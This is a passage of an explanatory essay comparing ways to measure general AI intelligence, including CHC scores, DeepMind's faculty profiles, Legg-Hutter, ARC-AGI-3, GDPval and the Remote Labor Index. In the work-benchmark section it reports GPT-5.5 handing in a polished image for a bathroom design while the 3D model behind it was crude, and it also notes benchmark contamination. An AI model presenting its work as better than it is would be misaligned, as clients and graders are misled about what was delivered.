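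In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a year old, and newer models may have closed some of the gaps. Other people could update it, because Hendrycks and colleagues specified kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. This also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but examiners may grade the same system differently. The grades are also coarse. For example, GPT-5's planning is worth a single point.

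Examiners could disagree most about workarounds, such as feeding a model long records of earlier work each time to make up for its lack of lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it gives a false impression of generality, because it is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. A test with long delays and a lot of material would settle most of the disagreement. If the workaround fails, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict, the system will do badly under either approach, but if it still works after months, there is little reason to deny that the system can remember.

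### How the averaging rule changes the total

The 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a system can make up for a complete failure in one domain by doing well in others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He proposes the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

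M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. Lower values of *p* penalise unevenness more. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches −∞ the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 810/10 = 81. Its geometric mean is 0, because a single zero makes the product zero. The table compares this system with others, including GPT-5. GPT-5's domain scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30.

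| Profile | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Nine at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 73 | 0 |
| Nine at 90, one at 1 | 81 | 75 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 30 | 60 | 57 | 54 |

Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30 adds 3 points to its arithmetic mean but 54 to its geometric mean. People who think strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another would call this a small improvement, while those who disagree would call it a very large one.

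To avoid choosing a single value of *p*, Fourati averages M(*p*) over all values from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (He puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, one point higher than the sum of the published domain scores.) Any zero score would make M(*p*) zero for half of that range, so he replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16%.

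That replacement strongly affects the result. If it were 1% of full marks instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its average over the range about 36%. A short test can hardly distinguish an ability of one millionth from one of 1%, so much of the difference between 24% and 36% comes from a choice that no measurement supports. Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over mental abilities are different quantities.

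The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati used a weighted geometric mean within each domain as well, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, because it failed the one subtest on adapting to unstated rules. Its visual score fell from 40% to about 1%. Many people would fail if the geometric mean were applied to every narrow ability. A well-educated adult who cannot keep a beat would score zero for rhythm, and therefore zero overall.

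Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the task, so no formula can determine this in advance for all tasks. A system without lasting memory may be excellent at answering separate legal questions but useless at running a case for a year. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

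### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues report only a profile. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

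Both groups started from research on people, but their lists differ. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several domains and have no separate domain for attention or metacognition. They give speed 10% of the total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it partly depends on hardware and network connections. A system that thought as well as a person but very slowly could therefore match people in all ten of DeepMind's faculties and still fall short of 100% on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll score.

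The DeepMind protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, checked by outsiders, and varied in difficulty and format, because the format alone can raise or lower a score.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages, with their margins of error, make up its cognitive profile.

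Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system below the human median in any faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten faculties probably does well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

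This protocol replaces an examiner's idea of a well-educated adult with measurements of actual people. At most half of people can be above the median in any one faculty, and if the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above it in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but it cannot exceed half and is probably much smaller. Most people in the sample would therefore have what Burnell and colleagues call significant weaknesses, and a machine with the same result need not be less general than a typical person.

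Burnell and colleagues profile hypothetical systems. Profiling real ones requires suitable tests for each faculty, and they found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### A competition to fill the gaps

In March 2026 DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, invited the public to design tests for those faculties and for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced prizes totalling $200,000, with entries due by 16 April and results promised for 1 June.

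The competition produced at least one usable set of games, Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. zxsimon describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In its Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a player may have to abandon a plan that was working. In one game, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku had put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and it kept building even after writing that this was a critical mistake.

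In the Battle Games, each side has three creatures, and the player must discover by experiment which types beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept testing the alternatives until about turn 13, when the rules reversed. It then stuck to choices that had become poor. In both games, the models had trouble because they failed to act on what they had already found out, not because they lacked planning knowledge. A test of factual knowledge would not reveal this failure.

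All five people who tried the games found them easy. But five volunteers are far from the representative sample that the protocol requires, so Turn Bench cannot yet place a model at a human percentile. zxsimon also concedes that the games do not closely resemble real work and that he did not show that the results hold under different prompts. A model may lose because it lacks the ability or because the instructions failed to bring it out.

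zxsimon also considered how to test metacognition without relying on what a model reports about its own confidence. His idea was to let the model bet. Suppose a correct answer earns $1, a wrong one costs $4 and declining to answer costs nothing. If *q* is the chance of being right, answering pays off on average only when *q* − 4(1 − *q*) > 0, that is, when *q* is above 80%. A model that keeps answering but is right only 60% of the time is overconfident. The inference holds only if the model understands the bet and tries to maximise its average winnings. Even so, it would put a number on the complaint that models cannot tell where their knowledge runs out.

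Jaggedness also appears when a model answers the same question repeatedly. In November 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a DeepMind test of 544 prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the test checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once. This matters in long tasks, where a high average score per step can hide how often the whole task fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes ten steps without error only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

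### Hard cases

An accountant might lose the ability to form lasting memories after an injury but keep everything she learned before. She would get no points for memory storage, so her Cattell-Horn-Carroll score could not exceed 90% and her geometric mean would be 0. In DeepMind's profile she would fall far below the median in memory and probably in learning. Yet she could still reason about tax law, hold a conversation and solve an unfamiliar puzzle in an afternoon, and few people would say she has no general intelligence.

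A defender of the criterion could reply that it concerns the normal human range, which the accountant no longer covers. This is correct, but the criterion then tests whether a system matches the human range, not whether it has any general intelligence. The accountant has lost part of her general intelligence, because she could not learn a new trade over a year. A zero in one faculty therefore limits which unfamiliar tasks a person can manage, and the same should be true of a machine with that gap.

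Suppose a system is superhuman in nine faculties and very poor in the tenth. Both methods give it little extra credit for exceeding human performance, because the Cattell-Horn-Carroll score is capped at 10% per domain and a system can outperform at most 100% of the human sample. Burnell and colleagues would conclude that the system does not match the generality of human intelligence. How much this matters depends on which faculty is weak. A system with poor social cognition might still do most of mathematics, while one that could not learn would be confined to what it already knew. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

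A system that falls short of AGI could still be harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can design pandemic pathogens and one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids.

A list of human abilities also has no place for abilities that people lack. A creature that finds its way by echoes and has no sight would score nothing for visual processing and get no credit for its sonar, although it might navigate better than we do. Burnell and colleagues partly allow for this. They note that a system may not need every human sense to behave intelligently, and they expect future versions of their list to include abilities that only machines have.

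Their treatment of text suggests how to do it. They require language models to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it, but not to read by eye. An examiner could likewise ask whether the echo-locating creature can find a route or avoid an obstacle, whichever sense it uses. This works for abilities that serve a human purpose by other means. An ability that serves no human purpose cannot be compared with human performance, and a low score on a list of human abilities would be weak evidence of how general a mind with such abilities is.

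## Learning new tasks efficiently

A profile of abilities shows what a system can do, but not how much training it needed. Suppose two people drive equally well, one after ten lessons and the other after five hundred. We would expect the quicker learner to cope better with a motorcycle or a boat that neither has tried. Developers can give a machine the equivalent of far more than five hundred lessons, so its skill at a familiar task is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

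*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that presents ARC Prize's current test, explains how developers can use training data to make a model skilled at a chosen kind of task. The model invents many tasks of that kind and attempts them, and a reliable program checks its answers. The developers then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat the cycle. After millions of tasks, the model has seen something close to almost any question an examiner could ask, so it hardly needs to adapt. The method works in any subject where a computer can check the answers and someone will pay for the data. A high score may therefore reflect how much developers have invested in a subject, and it is little evidence of skill in subjects they have neglected.

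### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine learning, proposed a measure of intelligence that makes no reference to people. They wanted a definition that covered human intelligence and other possible kinds, and that was formal, objective and usable as a practical test. The measure they set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is a sum over environments:

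Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes.
- μ is an environment, a computable process that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum (Σ) runs over all such environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
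- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

A toy case with two agents and three environments shows how the sum works. One agent, the "pattern player", has memorised one irregular sequence of button presses and repeats it in every environment. The other, the "learner", tries things out and adapts.

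| Rewarded behaviour | K | Weight | Pattern player's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the same button every time | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternating between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Following the irregular sequence | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **Intelligence (weighted sum)** | | | **0.22** | **0.34** |

The learner's score is 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.34. The pattern player is perfect in the most complex environment, but that adds only 1/32 to its score, so it ranks as less intelligent.

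Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. One reason to doubt it is that the environments people care about are complicated. Every ten extra bits of complexity cut an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, so an agent that was hopeless at anything as complicated as running a hospital would lose almost none of its score. Some weighting is still necessary, because if every possible environment counted equally, all learning methods would do equally well on average. Each would gain in some environments exactly what it lost in others.

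The measure is also impossible to calculate exactly. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, but no general procedure can tell which of the long-running ones will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value but nobody can know how close it has come. They concede that this makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test.

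The scores also depend on the choice of reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. If we switch to a machine that has the irregular sequence built in as a basic instruction, so that the three values of K become 5, 4 and 2, the pattern player scores 0.30 and the learner 0.18, although neither agent has changed. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that any computable agent, however foolish, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. The measure therefore falls short of two of the original aims, objectivity and practical use, though it remains a precise statement of the idea that intelligence is success across many environments.

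### Generality depends on which tasks count

Choosing a reference machine in effect sets how much each task counts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every claim of AGI needs such a choice. On his definition, a system is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time and experience. The system must then satisfy nine conditions, several of which concern learning. It has to become competent at a new task after limited practice, and experience with earlier tasks has to help with later ones.

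Majumdar proves that changing the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a definition lets a system fail 5% of its tasks, and a system fails 4%. Replacing slightly more than 1% of the tasks with ones it fails would disqualify it. Majumdar's proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5% in this example, although he concludes that arbitrarily small changes can overturn a verdict. Smaller changes are enough only when a system is already near the limit. A system that failed 0.1% of its tasks would still qualify until almost 5% of them were replaced. Anyone who claims AGI under such a definition should therefore report by what margin the system passed and which tasks it attempted.

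He also argues that no system can certify its own generality. This argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Every agent and every task has a finite description, such as its program code.
2. A computer can simulate any agent at work on any task, within the resource budget.
3. Whether an agent is an AGI depends only on its behaviour and not on how its code is written.
4. Some agents qualify as AGI and others do not.

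Majumdar then applies Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. The theorem states that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can read the code of every other program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. Majumdar infers that no computable procedure gives the right verdict on every agent, and so no agent can contain such a procedure.

This result rules out a single method that judges every agent correctly, but a particular agent might still reach a correct and well-supported verdict on whether it is an AGI. The result applies equally to outside examiners and to the system itself. The use of Rice's theorem is questionable, because the theorem depends on programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have to stop when their budget runs out. If the list of tasks were finite, an examiner could run any agent on every task and count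 the failures. In practice the list is far too long, so any examiner has to judge from a sample.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, defined intelligence in a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence", as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. How efficient it is depends on three quantities:

- *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before it begins, whether evolution, a programmer or earlier training put that knowledge there.
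- *Experience* is the relevant information that it takes in while it learns.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the final test departs from what the system practised. It is zero if the solution that worked in practice also works, unchanged, in the test.

In simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task earns credit in proportion to

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

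Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The first began with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second began with priors of 0.3 and needed experience of 0.9, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.5. The first is therefore four times as efficient. A system that practised on the test questions would have a ratio of zero, because the task's generalisation difficulty would be zero for that system.

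Chollet defines all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so they can't be calculated exactly, for the same reason that K can't. It is also impossible to say how much of the solution to a new puzzle a trained network already contains. He therefore designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, meant to hold priors and experience roughly equal for everyone who takes it. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", the basic ideas about objects, space and the like that people acquire very early. Every puzzle has its own rule, so it is hard to prepare by memorising old puzzles.

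This worked for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly until late 2024, when developers trained them to reason at length before answering. But ARC Prize now believes that the makers of leading models have, deliberately or not, raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, by training on similar puzzles.

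Its main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits without naming the test or saying which colour each digit stood for. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This is strong evidence that ARC puzzles were in the model's training data, but it does not show how much they raised its score. ARC Prize had kept its official questions private, but they were similar enough to the public ones for training on the public ones to help.

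### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions do not help. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

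The designers tried to control for prior knowledge. They left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on core knowledge: objects persist, things fall and bounce, some shapes lie inside others, and some objects pursue goals. They considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This test is a rough, computable version of the idea behind K, that things are similar if a short program covers both. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on some opening levels.

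Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The remaining 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practice on the public set helps less than it did with the earlier tests.

### Counting actions

For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

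level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

The baseline is the median among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. Suppose five people finished a level in 7, 8, 10, 14 and 30 actions. The baseline is 10. A system that also takes 10 actions scores 100%, while one that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%. A system that takes 8 would score 156%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. (The printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.)

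The paper also gives the example of a system that takes 100 actions and scores 1%. This could not happen on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. If a system matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, needs twice as many actions on level 4 and fails level 5, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15, or 47%. A system cannot make up for unfinished levels by being unusually efficient on the others, because its score for the game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. The total score is the average of the game scores.

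Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a system can reason at length or draft and discard plans between moves without losing points. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it an "opinionated decision" to use the number of actions as a proxy for data, time, computing power and risk. This fits Chollet's definition in one respect, because each action gives the system a little experience of the game. But it leaves out everything the system learned before the game began, which for a language model includes a large part of what people have written. The score measures learning fairly only if that earlier knowledge is of little use in the games.

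### How humans can "solve 100%" and average 48%

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It bases this on sessions in San Francisco with members of the public, not selected for any special ability. Its publications give the number of participants as 458, 486 and "approximately 500". Each person had 90 minutes, tried about nine games, and received $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game solved. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

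These people tried 414 candidate games. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them, usually out of about ten, had independently completed every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people completed each game in the test, which the selection rule guarantees, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players completed every level in 145 (42%) of them. All ten people who tried the game labelled r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

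OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same public records that the average tester scored 48%. The two figures are compatible. Suppose ten people try a one-level game. Four finish it, in 80, 90, 100 and 150 actions, and six give up. The baseline is the third-best result, 100 actions. The three quickest players each score 100%, the maximum for a whole game, the fourth scores 44%, and the other six score zero. The game counts as solvable by humans, but the average score is 34%.

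The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, since the human figure describes the best of about ten people and the AI figure describes a single system. But the gap was large by any measure. Even the average tester, by OpenAI's estimate, scored roughly a hundred times as much as the models of March 2026, and on the public games at least, people succeeded completely in nearly half of their attempts.

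The right human baseline depends on the claim. ARC Prize's definition of AGI refers to any skill *a human can* acquire, so it is reasonable to ask whether a system can solve every game that some people solve. If the claim is only that a machine learns as well as an ordinary person, the 48% figure is the better comparison, although it comes from the easier public games and from a company whose own models are scored on the test.

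### From under 1% to 62.7% in six months

When ARC Prize released the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models. The semi-private games are harder for people too, so Astra probably did better than the average person would.

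Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned between moves. On the same harness, ARC Prize measured 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting, 38.6% at "medium" and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2%, so more reasoning did not always help. The run at the maximum setting cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, before bonuses. Astra needed few actions, but measured by cost it was a far less efficient learner than a person.

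ARC Prize compared Astra directly with people on the harness that gave Astra its best score, 99.9%. Astra used fewer actions than the median human solver on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even after they could solve the games. It now observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The comparison is demanding because the median for each level excludes people who gave up on it.

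The result also supports another of momom2's complaints, that the scoring hides superhuman performance. A system that used half as many actions as the baseline would score 400% if scores weren't capped. Because of the cap, the test can no longer measure how far ahead of people a system is.

It is less clear how much the games measure learning from scratch. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games, and compared 144 successful plays with published records of language models on the same games. Both the people and the models drew on games they already knew. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, and dropped the idea when it did not work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another interpreted a game through the electronic puzzle Lights Out. They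 made such analogies in 26% of the human plays and 22% of the successful model runs, although the designers had tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. A model that has read about thousands of puzzles may therefore start with useful knowledge that the action count does not measure.

Liu and colleagues also looked for cases where players correctly identified a rule before seeing it operate. This happened with 4.0% of the rules in the human plays and 7% to 11% in the records of five model setups. The difference fits the suspicion that the models started with more relevant knowledge, but people may not say aloud everything they guess, whereas a model's written record tends to be fuller. People and models differed more in how they described the rules. Half of the human plays included a rough description, such as "the enemy follows me", compared with 14% of successful model runs, which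 also contained exact distances and timings. Both groups corrected about three-quarters of their mistaken beliefs about the rules, though the comparison included only successful human plays.

Liu and colleagues report that models with well-designed harnesses now score so close to the maximum on the public games that the games no longer distinguish between them. ARC Prize disregards public scores when it judges progress towards AGI, because the public games are not held out. Models have also improved since Astra's test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of model performance, so 62.7% may not remain the best score on the standard harness for long.

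### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not treat a full score as proof of AGI, a warning it also gave when it launched the test. The games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Outside such games, people often have to act without knowing whether a problem has a solution or what a good one would look like.

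This position is consistent with ARC Prize's earlier statement, published with its records of human play, that "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt," provided that an AGI must be able to succeed in the games but a system can succeed in them without being AGI. ARC Prize could still be accused of moving the goalposts, because Astra has since matched and surpassed people on its measure of action efficiency.

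The charge is stronger against the series of tests as a whole. ARC Prize describes the gap it wants to measure as a moving target, and it answers each success with a harder test. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and a system's ability to improve itself. If it never says which results would be enough, no system could ever satisfy it. Its definition suggests that the tests omit skills that take people far longer to learn than these games. Learning a language or a trade means building on the same knowledge for months or years, and a test with a median attempt of 7.4 minutes can't show whether a machine could do that.

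## Doing human work

An employee has to understand instructions, learn the job and correct mistakes, and an employer judges all of these together when deciding whether the work is worth paying for. OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI has also used other wordings. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems", which could cover a machine that follows a fixed procedure. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. In April, Altman (2026) restated the mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI. The Charter's version is the easiest to test because people already judge and price each other's work. Two tests from 2025 come close to applying it.

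### GDPval: set tasks, compared blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer.

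For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred its work or declared a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the first round, 47.6%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

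GDPval includes no manual work and no contact with colleagues or clients, and each prompt supplies everything the model needs. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that it had to find the relevant data and work out the right format itself.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects, accepted or rejected

For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already finished, most of them from the online marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, any files the worker needs, and the professional's finished product, and all but ten are private. The projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, though the medians were only 11.5 hours and $200.

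An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators then decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first round the best agent, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of projects. Across all the agents, 46% of the products were of poor quality, 18% included corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

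Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reproduces the ranking of 10 November, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8%.

Better test conditions probably explain part of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the necessary software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

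### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

Three OpenAI models have scores on both tests:

| Model | GDPval (wins or ties) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 6.3% |

The most likely reason for the gap is the kind of product each benchmark requires. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for the research institute Epoch AI, notes that GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing and end in a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index favours work that evaluators can judge by eye or ear, such as a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations. AI systems are generally weaker at such work than at text. These projects also have many parts that must be consistent with one another, so one bad file can make the whole delivery unacceptable.

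The greater length of the freelance projects does not seem to be another reason. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that people do more quickly, such as transcribing music.

The results also depend on how carefully graders check the work. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. Only a grader who opened the 3D file would notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI system as the judge, the system passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

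Brand and Burnham think even very high scores on these tests would not show that AI can take over whole jobs. In an ordinary job, people have to find out what a client wants, respond to feedback and work within their firm's policies. Epoch AI has since tried to get closer to these conditions by testing models on tasks its own staff do regularly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. The marks include partial credit, so the models did not necessarily finish 65% of the tasks to a usable standard.

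### What the Charter leaves open

Whether any of these results satisfies the Charter depends on how we read its terms.

"Highly autonomous" could mean that nobody helps while the system works, or that nobody has to check the result either. The difference is large. Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and that GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review its work, and would have had to redo the 61% of tasks on which it did not beat the professional. With GPT-5's help, a task would therefore take an average of about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a speedup of only 1.12 times. This calculation slightly understates the benefit, since a human professional's work often needs checking too. Later models need less correction, but they still fall short of running whole processes alone. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%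 on AutomationBench, which Business Standard describes as a test of automating multi-step workflows.

"Outperform" is stricter than "match". GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 71% of comparisons on GDPval, but it beat them in only 50% and tied in the other 21%. The comparison could also take cost into account. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They can compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks.

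Whether a system can do "most" work depends on how work is measured. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. It also depends on which work is counted. Anthropic's estimate implies that physical tasks take up well over a third of American working hours, and neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index covers them. If computer work made up 55% of all paid work by value, a system that outperformed people at 85% of computer work would outperform them at only 47% of all paid work, and would not meet the Charter's definition.

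"Economically valuable" work is presumably work that someone pays for. That includes nursing a stranger but not one's own parent, though both require the same abilities. A profit target, such as the roughly $100 billion reportedly written into one OpenAI contract, is an even worse measure of ability, because a company that gave a capable system away would never reach it.

GPT-5.5's GDPval score would be enough for desk work if "doing human work" is interpreted as generously as possible. No system is close to meeting a stricter standard that requires finishing projects unsupervised across the whole economy.

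### Time horizons, and a rule about cheating

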